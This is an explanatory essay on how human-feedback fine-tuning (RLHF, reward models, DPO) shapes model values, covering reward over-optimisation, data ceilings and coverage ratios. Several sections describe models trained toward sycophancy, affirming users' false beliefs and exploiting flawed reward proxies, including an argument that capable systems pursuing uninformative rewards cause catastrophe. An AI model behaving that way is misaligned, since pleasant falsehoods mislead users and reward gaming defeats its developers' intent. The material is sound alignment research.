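# How Narrow, Heavily Weighted Human Feedback Affects the Robustness of a Fine-Tuned Model's Values

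## How human judgements shape a model's values

A large language model first learns by predicting the next word in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. The pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further on human judgements of how it should respond. This stage, called fine-tuning, gives an assistant much of what its users would recognise as its manner and values, such as whether it flatters them, how readily it admits ignorance, and what it refuses to do.

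Good judgements take time and money to collect, so developers have fewer than they would like. The judgements may cover only a small part of the situations in which the model will be used (narrow feedback), and some may influence training far out of proportion to their number (heavily weighted feedback). A model that such feedback has changed greatly may behave well in the situations people checked and badly elsewhere. Assessing this risk requires a rough understanding of how the training works.

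### From example answers to a score

The standard procedure has three steps. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces it to InstructGPT, the OpenAI model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Later recipes add more rounds and extra training on problems whose answers a program can check, but the parts below remain in use.

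The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good responses to a set of prompts, and the model trains to reproduce them by reducing this loss:

−Σₜ log π(wₜ | x, w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

The loss adds up a penalty for each word wₜ of the example response, and the penalty is larger when the model gives that word a lower probability π after the prompt x and the words before it. Pretraining uses the same loss, but in fine-tuning developers leave the prompt out of the sum, so that the model learns to answer questions rather than ask them, and they change the model in much smaller steps.

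Choosing the better of two answers is usually easier than writing a good one, so the second step collects comparisons. A comparison is one human judgement that one of two responses to the same prompt is better. To turn comparisons into scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response has a hidden quality r:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

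The chance that a person prefers response y⁺ to response y⁻ depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. The chance is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if y⁺ scores 1 point higher, and 98% if it scores 4 points higher. The rule allows for disagreement, which is common. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

A reward model then learns the scores. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model, altered to output a single number, and its training reduces the following quantity, averaged over all comparisons:

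−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss is large when the rejected response scores higher than the chosen one, and close to zero when the chosen response scores much higher. The formula has no term for the reason for the choice.

In the third step the language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. The aim is to maximise

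E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

This is the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution of responses, π, has moved from the starting model's, π₀, and β sets how heavily this movement is penalised. Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and is reliable only for responses similar to those in its training data. Past some point, a higher score no longer means a better answer, a problem called over-optimisation.

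The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put to use:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The ideal trained model takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. If one response scores one point higher than another, training multiplies the odds in its favour by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A slight preference in the reward model can therefore make the language model almost certain to favour one response over the other.

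Rafailov and colleagues also ran the solution backwards. If the scores determine the best model, then one can recover the scores from the model, and a separate reward model becomes unnecessary. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the comparisons themselves by reducing

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with a response's score replaced by how much likelier the response has become since training began. DPO also weights the comparisons automatically. A pair that the model currently ranks wrongly by 3 points gets 95% of the maximum weight, and a pair that it ranks correctly by 3 points gets 5%. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that DPO enforces the limit on how far the model moves from its starting point only at the ideal solution, not during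 the training that leads to it. In their view, this explains why DPO overfits more easily than reinforcement learning with an explicit penalty.

### Number, breadth, weight and size of update

Complaints about "too little feedback" tend to run together four quantities that developers set at different points in this process.

The number of human judgements depends on how the data is collected. For InstructGPT, OpenAI gathered example responses to about 13,000 prompts and comparisons on 33,000, and ran reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels. According to Lambert, Tülu 3, a later open recipe, used about a million preference pairs. The number of comparisons can overstate how much information they provide. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 largely redundant comparisons. When the researchers shuffled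 comparisons from the same ranking into the data as separate items, the reward model overfitted within a single pass.

Breadth, the range of situations that the judgements come from, is also a matter of collection, but of which prompts and which people rather than how many. Among InstructGPT's comparison prompts, 45.6% asked the model to generate text, 12.4% were open questions and 1.9% asked it to extract information. More than 96% of the data was in English, and about 40 contractors did the judging. Another million comparisons from the same mix would have multiplied the number and left the breadth where it was. (Coverage, meaning how well the judgements represent what the model will meet or produce in use, is the more formal version of this idea.)

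Developers can set the weight of each judgement, or how much it counts, in several ways. One is to adjust the loss. OpenAI stopped its reward model from overfitting by averaging the loss over all the comparisons from a prompt, so that a prompt with 36 comparisons counted no more than one with six. For Llama 2, Meta trained its reward models to leave a wider gap in score where labellers had expressed a stronger preference, but it dropped this for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns. Developers can also repeat the data. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on its example responses 16 times because human ratings kept improving, even though the model's fit to held-out examples worsened after the first pass. Developers usually train reward models for only one pass. In reinforcement learning, the weight of human preferences depends on their share of the reward. Lambert reports that the last stage of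 training DeepSeek's R1 combined automatic checks on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences.

The size of the update is how far training moves the model. It depends on the learning rate, the number of training steps and β, and researchers usually measure it by KL divergence from the starting model. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in supervised fine-tuning, thirty times lower.

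These quantities are distinct, but a developer can rarely change one without changing another. Training on a dataset for ten passes instead of one shows the model each judgement ten times, but it also takes ten times as many steps. An experiment that varies only the number of passes therefore cannot separate the effect of weight from the effect of a larger update.

### Values as patterns of behaviour

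No one can read a value such as honesty directly from a model's internals, so a learned value is best defined by behaviour, as a trained tendency to favour some outcomes or actions over others, judged across situations. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) define a value more precisely as a function that takes a scenario with two available actions and returns one of them. They test values in scenarios where two values return different actions, and built 11,188 such scenarios from 66 values in the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its models.

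A learned value is robust if it holds in situations unlike the training data, and brittle if it does not. An assistant might be truthful about delivery dates but tell a frightened patient that his false belief is correct. Either its honesty is brittle, or it never learned honesty, only some other tendency that produced the same behaviour when the subject was deliveries. Its behaviour with deliveries cannot show which explanation is right. Telling them apart requires a distinguishing case, which is a situation where the intended value and a rival that also fits the training data would lead to different actions.

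Values also come in degrees. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of polite speech from psychology, in which a speaker weighs being informative, being kind and making a good impression. In one test scene, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star and asks how it was. People who want to be both kind and informative call it "not amazing". The researchers can estimate how much weight a language model gives each goal from many such choices.

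Written descriptions of values are a poor guide to how the values interact. Liu and colleagues trained models on sets of 4,000 comparisons, each chosen to express a single value, and measured how behaviour shifted on the other values. The similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted these side effects, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The network's internal activity while applying the values was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45, but it still left most of the variation unexplained.

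### Two hundred customer-service chats

Suppose a shop has 200 comparisons from its customer-service chats, and in every one the chosen reply was both polite and honest while the rejected reply was neither. Customers asked when their parcels would come, and the polite reply gave the right date while the curt one gave a wrong date. A very simple reward model might add *a* points for politeness and *b* points for honesty. The chosen reply would then always score *a* + *b* more than the rejected one, and the loss on each comparison would be −log σ(*a* + *b*).

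The loss depends only on the sum. A customer might write that she is sure her coffee machine is still under guarantee when it is not. Of two possible replies, one warmly agrees with her and the other bluntly corrects her. The gap in favour of the honest reply is *b* − *a*, which the 200 comparisons never tested.

| Points for politeness (*a*) | Points for honesty (*b*) | Loss on each of the 200 comparisons | Chance that the blunt, honest reply wins |
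|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.018 | 2% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.018 | 50% |
| 0 | 4 | 0.018 | 98% |

All three reward models fit the data equally well and would pass a test on a thousand more chats of the same kind.

Copying the 200 comparisons ten times does not help, because each copy raises *a* and *b* by the same amount. Their sum grows, but their difference stays what it was before training. The reward model becomes more confident in the cases it already had right, and the rest still depend on the starting model. The starting model's influence on those cases may even grow during training. If politeness registers three times as strongly as honesty in the starting model's internal features, its contribution to the score grows nine times as fast (its weight grows three times as fast, and each unit of weight adds three times as much to the score), and the gap widens with every further pass.

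Extra weight has the same effect as copying when the 200 comparisons are the only data, but it can do more damage when there are others. Suppose 20 comparisons from elsewhere do set honesty against politeness. If all 220 count equally, those 20 supply 9% of the initial push on the reward model; if each customer-service comparison has a weight of 100, they supply 0.1%. A long enough run would still learn from them, because comparisons that the model already fits have less and less effect on training, but a run that stops on schedule might not. The later update then magnifies any remaining bias, and a larger update magnifies it more. Half a point of reward in favour of politeness multiplies the odds of the pleasant falsehood by 1.6 when β is 1, and by about 150 when β is 0.1.

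More varied cases help only if some are distinguishing cases, in which courtesy and accuracy conflict. Chats from hotels and banks in which the two again go together would add breadth without separating them. The 20 conflicts do separate them, because each adds a term −log σ(*b* − *a*), which shrinks only as the model favours honesty more strongly over courtesy. This assumes that the labellers picked the honest reply. If they picked the pleasant one, the same cases robustly teach the wrong value. InstructGPT shows why the labellers' choice can't be taken for granted. Where criteria conflicted, OpenAI prioritised helpfulness to the user in training, but then asked labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

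Something like this also happens in real networks, which have billions of dials. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote answers from real conversations to sound warmer, aiming to keep the content the same, and fine-tuned five models on the result. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), the preprint of the same study, reports a small dataset of 3,667 message pairs from 1,617 conversations, with two passes over them. Error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except in the smallest model. As a control, the researchers rewrote the same conversations in a cold style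 and trained three of the models on those. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before, so fine-tuning in itself did not cause the warm models' higher error rates.

The researchers' explanation is that warmth in human writing goes together with not contradicting people, and that a model trained on human writing inherits the link. The study used example answers rather than comparisons, and the rewriting may have changed some content, so the study is related to the customer-service example but doesn't test it directly.

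There is also evidence that the starting model matters. Murthy and colleagues tracked the weights on informativeness and kindness through eight training runs that combined two starting models, two feedback datasets and two algorithms. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model appeared to matter more than the choice of feedback. The datasets affected how the weights changed in each model, but they did not bring the two models' weights together. Each run made only one pass over the comparisons, so heavier training might have produced different results.

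*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports a starker result. It compares 278 models that differed only in their random starting points and the order of their pretraining data, and that reached nearly the same pretraining loss. After fine-tuning on the same task, their generalisation accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and accuracy on familiar data did not predict which models would generalise well. The task had nothing to do with values, but as in the table above, models that fit the familiar data equally well behaved very differently beyond it.

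### The claim in its strong and weaker forms

The strong form of the claim is that few judgements and a large update always produce brittle values. The two-dial example is a theoretical counterexample: if the starting model leans towards honesty, 200 uninformative comparisons will leave it honest, even with an enormous weight. One well-documented case of a small dataset instilling a value that holds in unfamiliar situations would refute the claim empirically.

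There is some reason to expect such cases. The LIMA paper argued that fine-tuning mostly selects a style the model already has, so a fairly small set of examples should suffice. Lambert agrees that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially, but objects that the gains appear on a narrow set of tests and do not always carry over to harder ones, which is close to saying that they are brittle.

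Several weaker claims are more plausible, and they can be true or false separately:

- Fewer judgements and a larger update make brittle values more likely, for a given starting model and a given breadth of feedback. A single counterexample does not touch this; it needs averages over many training runs.
- Narrow feedback gives brittle values however many judgements there are. The test is to vary breadth while holding the number fixed.
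- Heavy weighting and large updates do not create a bad value, but magnify whichever lean the judgements left unsettled. If so, they should do little harm where the data contain enough distinguishing cases.
- Wider coverage of the intended environment prevents most of the trouble. This could fail even if the other three hold, since the distinguishing cases that matter may be ones that nobody thought to collect.

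## How large an update a given number of comparisons can support

Over-optimisation is expensive to study with human judges, because researchers have to measure how good a model's responses really are at many stages of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by replacing the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treating its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as better. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and used their scores as proxy rewards. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold rewards.

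### The rise and fall of the gold reward

One of their two methods was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which an unchanged language model writes n responses to a prompt and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy reward. This selection still shifts the distribution of responses, by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n from the original. The divergence is 5.9 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural) for the best of 1,000 responses and 10 nats for the best of 60,000.

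Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward followed two simple formulas:

best-of-n: d(u − v·d)

reinforcement learning: d(u − v·log d)

Here u and v are constants fitted to each proxy. In both cases the gold reward rises and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps climbing. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = u/(2v). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

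One of their test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten responses, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among a hundred, it scored a rambling answer about a tornado highest. The proxy reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, though. Among 30,000 responses, the proxy's top-scoring answer was about potholes, and its gold reward was higher than that of "A sponge".

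Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold reward. If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, then picking high-scoring responses selects partly for quality and partly for luck. When the two have equal variance, half of any rise in the proxy reward is a rise in gold reward, so the gold reward grows more slowly but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to heavily optimised responses no longer resembling those the proxy learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

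They also varied the number of comparisons. Below about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and above that more data helped all of them. Other, unpublished results at OpenAI contradicted the finding that larger models need just as many comparisons to beat chance. To check whether the small datasets did badly because they gave too few training steps, the researchers compared four passes over 2,000 comparisons with one pass over 8,000 different ones, which takes the same number of steps. A reward model that always guesses 50% has a loss of 0.693. One pass over the 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, four passes brought it to 0.684, and one pass over the 8,000 brought it to 0.655. After optimisation, the extra data had raised the gold reward a lot, while the extra passes had not raised it.

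This agrees with the customer-service example, where copying the 200 comparisons didn't settle the important question. But 2,000 comparisons was only just enough for these reward models to start working, so the control doesn't show what repetition does to a model that has already learned something.

### A ceiling on the gain

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how u and v depend on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one derived from a deliberately simple model.

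Imagine a large stock of possible responses. Each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ (a measure of spread here, no longer the logistic function). A prompt makes some of the responses suitable as answers, each with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompts to come. The starting model picks a suitable response without knowing anything about the rewards, so its expected reward is μ. The trained model may use the comparisons in any way at all, but its KL divergence from the starting model may be at most K on average. Its gain is its expected gold reward minus μ, and

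gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

There are two limits here, one from the size of the update and one from the data, and the lower one applies.

The limit on the update comes from a standard inequality. For any quantity f, the average of f under the trained model is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of eᶠ under the starting model. Let f be t times the reward's distance above μ, where t is any positive number. Under the starting model the reward is an ordinary normal draw, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

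gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The square root matches the initial rise in gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

For the data limit, note that M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. They carry no information about any other response, whose expected reward therefore stays at μ. The trained model can gain only by picking a response that annotators compared and that also suits the prompt, and on average there are at most 2pM of these. Let Z be the amount by which the best of them exceeds μ, or zero if none does. The gain is at most the expected value of Z. Since e raised to the power tZ is no more than 1 plus the sum of the same exponential over all the candidates,

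E[exp(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM · exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2)

The exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponential (Jensen's inequality), so taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and choosing the best t gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Suppose p is 0.01. With 1,000 comparisons, about 20 of the compared responses suit a typical prompt. The logarithm of 21 is about 3.0, so the ceiling is about 2.5σ. With 100,000 comparisons, the logarithm is about 7.6 and the ceiling is 3.9σ, so a hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by a little over half.

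| Comparisons (*M*) | Ceiling if *p* = 0.001 | Ceiling if *p* = 0.01 | Ceiling if *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5σ | 2.5σ | 3.3σ |
| 10,000 | 2.5σ | 3.3σ | 3.9σ |
| 100,000 | 3.3σ | 3.9σ | 4.5σ |

The same values recur along the diagonals because p and M enter the formula only as a product. Increasing either the overlap between prompts or the amount of data tenfold adds about 2.3 nats (the logarithm of 10) to the largest KL divergence that can still bring a gain. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise developers to let K grow in step with log(pM). In best-of-n sampling, 3.0 nats corresponds to picking the best of about 56 responses, and 7.6 nats to the best of about 5,400.

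A model may not be able to reach the ceiling. To show how close it can get, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses, compare every pair, and let the model choose the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt. With p fixed and M very large, this gets within a factor of about 1.4 of the ceiling. But their guarantee applies only when p√(2M) is at least 4, which for p = 0.01 means at least 80,000 comparisons. For 1,000 comparisons, then, 2.5σ is only an upper limit, and the actual gain may be smaller. Overlap also matters more in this scheme than in the ceiling, because the guaranteed gain depends on p√(2M), so increasing the overlap tenfold has the same effect as collecting a hundred times as many comparisons.

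The model uses the same p for every prompt, so it can't directly represent narrow feedback, but the proof works separately for each kind of prompt. Suppose a shop has 10,000 comparisons, whose overlap is 0.1 with questions about parcels and 0.001 with questions about guarantees. The ceiling is then 3.9σ for parcels and 2.5σ for guarantees. The data can support an update of 7.6 nats for parcels, more than twice what they can support for guarantees. Where the overlap is zero, the ceiling is zero for any number of comparisons. Copying comparisons doesn't raise the ceiling, because copies add no new responses. Changing the loss weights doesn't raise it either, because the proof covers every way of using the data, although bad weights could leave a fine-tuned model far below the ceiling.

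### Testing the curve

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxy models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 varied prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site, had a language model write 600 responses to each, and paired the responses into 300 comparisons per prompt. The smallest dataset had 600 comparisons (from two prompts) and the largest had 300,000. Each proxy then chose among 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold reward reached at any amount of selection.

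They fitted four curves to the results for ten dataset sizes. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. Peak reward clearly grows roughly logarithmically with M, but it is less clear whether the square root belongs in the formula. √log M and log M have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and a statistical test did not distinguish between them for the smallest proxy. With the two larger proxies and error-free labels, the test favoured √log M.

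The pattern held when the researchers added noise by drawing labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model. This changed 33.6% of the labels, but √log M still explained 95.1% of the variation for the smallest proxy. Results were also similar when they reweighted the 8,192 responses by the exact solution to the reinforcement learning objective instead of using best-of-n. The gold rewards weren't normally distributed, so the curve seems to apply more widely than its assumptions would suggest.

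Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the researchers could add data only by adding prompts. The curve that describes the benefit of more comparisons could therefore just as well describe the benefit of going from two prompts to 1,000. Collecting 300,000 comparisons on two prompts might have done hardly better than collecting 600. The fitted curves also had two free constants, which absorb σ and leave p unmeasured, so the study did not test the trade-off the model predicts between overlap and data.

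Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, partly separated the amount of feedback from its breadth. They held the number of ranked responses at 48,000 and spread them over more or fewer prompts. In one set of runs with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, 24,000 prompts with two responses each led to an average score of 53.8, and 12,000 prompts with four responses each led to 55.3. Most of their other tests of this trade-off also favoured more responses on fewer prompts. These results may not count against breadth, because the narrower dataset also had more comparisons. A ranking of four responses contains six comparisons and a ranking of two contains only one, so the narrower dataset had 72,000 comparisons against 24,000. The test prompts also came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the scores don't show how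 using fewer prompts affects the model on other kinds of prompts.

### From a ceiling to actual harm

Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), the ceiling stops rising, but it doesn't fall. In Aouad and colleagues' model, a larger budget never harms a system that makes the best use of its data, because the system can leave the surplus unused. The curves they fitted to their experiment cover only the peak gold reward for each dataset size, so they don't describe a decline after the peak either. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed also requires a proxy that gives its highest scores to responses that are worse than more ordinary ones.

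The kind of error in the proxy therefore matters as well as the amount of data. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if very large errors are rare enough ("light-tailed"), loosening the KL penalty still leads to responses of high real value. If large errors are more common ("heavy-tailed"), some models can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no better than the starting model. The errors they measured in real reward models looked light-tailed, but they warn that errors in future sources of reward may not be.

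Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, go further and derive harm, from a related model with stronger assumptions. A system takes actions that lead to outcomes, and most of the outcomes it could bring about are worth next to nothing. An untrained system flails and leaves the world roughly as it was, which is worth considerably more. A very capable system that pursues an almost uninformative reward brings about something close to a random outcome, and so does much worse than the useless one. To keep the expected value at or above a safety threshold s, the reward must contain at least this much information about what people want:

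bits needed ≥ (1/q) · D(s ‖ ε)

Here ε is roughly the value obtained by optimising an arbitrary reward, D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities s and ε, and q is the chance that a capable system could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. If s is 0.5, ε is 0.01 and q is one in a million, the formula gives about 2.3 million bits. A comparison supplies at most one bit, so 2 million comparisons would not be enough.

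That number depends almost entirely on q, which depends on how well the reward model generalises. The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by sorting outcomes into clusters of equal value, so that q becomes the chance of reaching a given cluster. They argue that q would stay tiny, but they assume that either every outcome in a cluster is attainable or none is. If the clusters were broad enough for a capable system to reach some cluster half the time, the same calculation would require fewer than five bits. The result is therefore alarming if the reward model generalises badly, but the requirement is almost trivial if it generalises well.

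They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, given any positive amount of information, some proxy reward, optimised gently enough, makes the system do better than an untrained one. Feedback too scarce to support a large update can therefore still support a small one.

### Responses that nobody compared

Aouad and colleagues' data limit rests on the same assumption, that comparisons carry no information about other responses. Taken literally, it is false of their own experiment. The 128 test prompts were new, and the proxies had almost certainly never seen any of the responses to them. With no overlap the ceiling is zero, yet the proxies achieved substantial gains. They did so by generalising, which neural networks do and the model's responses cannot. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised measure of how well preference data generalise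 across prompts, and that reading rescues the formula at the price of making p something nobody can count. (Coverage ratios are an attempt at a quantity that one can compute.)

A reward model can generalise quite far from the human judgements it was trained on. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. The larger model agreed with the labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the labellers agreed with one another (66.9%).

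Generalisation can also do harm that the simple model leaves out. In that model, an uncompared response has an expected reward of μ, so missing comparisons do no damage. A real reward model scores every response, whether or not it has learned anything relevant. The version of the shop's reward model that puts all its points on politeness gives the pleasant falsehood about the guarantee a high score, and the update then makes that falsehood more likely. On unfamiliar prompts, a real system can therefore exceed the ceiling if it generalises as people would wish, or end up below the starting model if it doesn't.

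### Human labels and trained models

Aouad and colleagues used no human labels and trained no language model against their proxies; they only selected or reweighted existing responses. Older experiments partly fill this gap, but they provide more evidence about the decline than about how it depends on M.

Stiennon and colleagues observed the decline with human labellers. They trained summarisers against one reward model with different KL penalties and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to the labellers' preferences. The researchers point to the small number of comparisons and the narrow range of summaries they came from, but this experiment varied only the size of the update, so it can't show how much each factor contributed.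 In a separate test, each doubling of the data between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. This logarithmic growth is consistent with slowly diminishing returns.

Inconsistent labels seem to cause the decline. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found the familiar rise and fall with 10,000 human comparisons. The fall disappeared when they used a single GPT-4 prompt as both labeller and judge, and returned when they simulated 13 different annotators and flipped a quarter of the labels. Aouad and colleagues' ceiling is the same with and without noise, but noise reduces the gain they can guarantee beneath it, so the two findings are compatible. The consistent labels still worked less well than human ones. People preferred the GPT-4-trained model's answers to a reference model's 50% of the time, against 55% for the model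 trained on human comparisons.

Direct training on comparisons has the same problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained summarisers with DPO and two similar methods, and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries. Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a loose limit on the update, most runs were at their best after a quarter of the data. Training on the rest made the model worse as it moved further from its starting point, even though it had not seen those comparisons before.

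These results also show why a developer can't take a KL setting directly from the formula. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same effect. They attribute this to best-of-n searching close to the starting model, while each step of reinforcement learning starts where the previous one ended. One of Stiennon and colleagues' summarisers had a KL divergence of 250, whereas log(1 + 2pM) is only about 12 even with p = 1 and all 64,832 of their published comparisons. Within a single method, the advice to let K grow with log(pM) may still be a sound rule for adjusting the budget as the data grow.

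A developer can also collect new comparisons as the model changes. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the whole RLHF cycle four times with a small language model and a simulated labeller, each time collecting comparisons of the current model's own responses. The new judgements therefore covered the kinds of responses the model gave after its last update. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, and training the reward model on the pooled comparisons from every round worked far better than using only the latest batch or a fixed-size sample. For most designs the gains diminished after three rounds, and all of them still showed a little over-optimisation after the fourth.

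## Measuring whether feedback covers the intended environment

Collecting new comparisons of a model's latest responses, as Wolf and colleagues did, keeps the data representative of what the model currently writes. But feedback also has to cover the prompts people will send, the setting in which the model works, and the people whose preferences count.

The shop's 200 comparisons were all about parcels, so they left out other kinds of prompts, such as questions about guarantees. If the shop later lets its assistant issue refunds, the setting changes too. The assistant will then take actions as well as write text for a person to read, and what it reads next will depend on what it has just done. Comparisons of chat replies don't include such actions or their results.

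Users want different things, so it matters whose preferences the feedback covers. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) represents a user's preferences as a direction, meaning the relative weight the user puts on two qualities. It defines a "preference coverage gap" as the set of directions not close to any direction in the training data. If every labeller likes thorough answers, the preferences of a user who wants one-line answers are in the gap.

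Developers usually check a reward model on comparisons held back from training. Those comparisons come from the same collection as the training data, so they share its prompts and labellers. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) lists less obvious shared features, such as response style, labelling procedure and accidental quirks of the dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that high accuracy on such a test can coexist with systematic failure on one group of prompts or for a minority of raters. If 2% of the test prompts are about guarantees, a reward model can get all of them wrong and still score 98%.

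Before release, developers have no sample of real use to compare with the feedback data. Logs from an earlier version are only a partial substitute, since people may ask a better model for different things. The new model's responses are even harder to anticipate, because they depend on training that has not happened yet. Some developers therefore collect feedback in rounds. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) cites Anthropic and Meta, which gave paid workers updated models about once a week. However, paid workers may not write the same prompts as customers.

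### The coverage ratio

Theorists often set the problem of prompts aside and ask only about responses. Their basic measure is the coverage ratio:

C = max π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the trained model's probability of giving response y to prompt x, and μ(y | x) is the probability of the same response in the distribution that supplied the comparisons. The maximum is over all prompts and responses. If the responses in the data came from a known model, a developer can calculate the ratio for any given response, unlike the overlap *p* in Aouad and colleagues' ceiling.

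Suppose a response has a probability of 1/1,000 in the data and 1/2 after training. Its ratio is 500, so an error in its score counts 500 times as much toward the average error after training. If the reward model overrates this response by 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and is right about everything else, its average error is 0.0008 on the data, which is too small to notice, and 0.4 on the trained model's responses.

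This doesn't require a large update. If the other responses keep their relative proportions, the KL divergence is about 2.8 nats. Limiting the KL divergence doesn't usefully limit the ratio either. A response whose probability rises from one in a million to one in 2,000 also has a ratio of 500, but the divergence can be less than 0.003 nats.

The ratio can also be misleadingly large because it treats every string of words as a separate response, even when two strings mean nearly the same thing. If training makes each word of a 200-word reply 5% more probable, the ratio for the whole reply is about 17,000, though the reply may be ordinary.

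### Global and partial coverage

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses coverage to explain why DPO often does worse than reinforcement learning on the same comparisons. In its analysis, the starting model writes the responses that people compare, so μ is π₀. Global coverage means the ratio stays below some constant for every model that training might produce. Partial coverage requires this only for models within a certain KL divergence of the starting model.

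Any ordinary language model formally has global coverage, because it gives every string of words some probability, but the coverage constant is too large to be useful. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-word replies. At least one of them must have a probability of 1 in 10⁴⁷⁰ or less, so the constant must be at least 10⁴⁷⁰. Xiong and colleagues likewise conclude that the number of possible responses makes uniform coverage extremely hard to achieve in practice.

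DPO needs global coverage because its loss is computed only from responses in the data. Suppose the data contain only replies A and B, which the starting model gives equally often, and A's reward is one point higher than B's. When β is 1, the ideal trained model gives A 73% of the time and B 27%. A model that gives A 7.3% of the time, B 2.7%, and a third reply that nobody compared 90% of the time has the same DPO loss, because the loss depends only on how the odds between A and B have changed.

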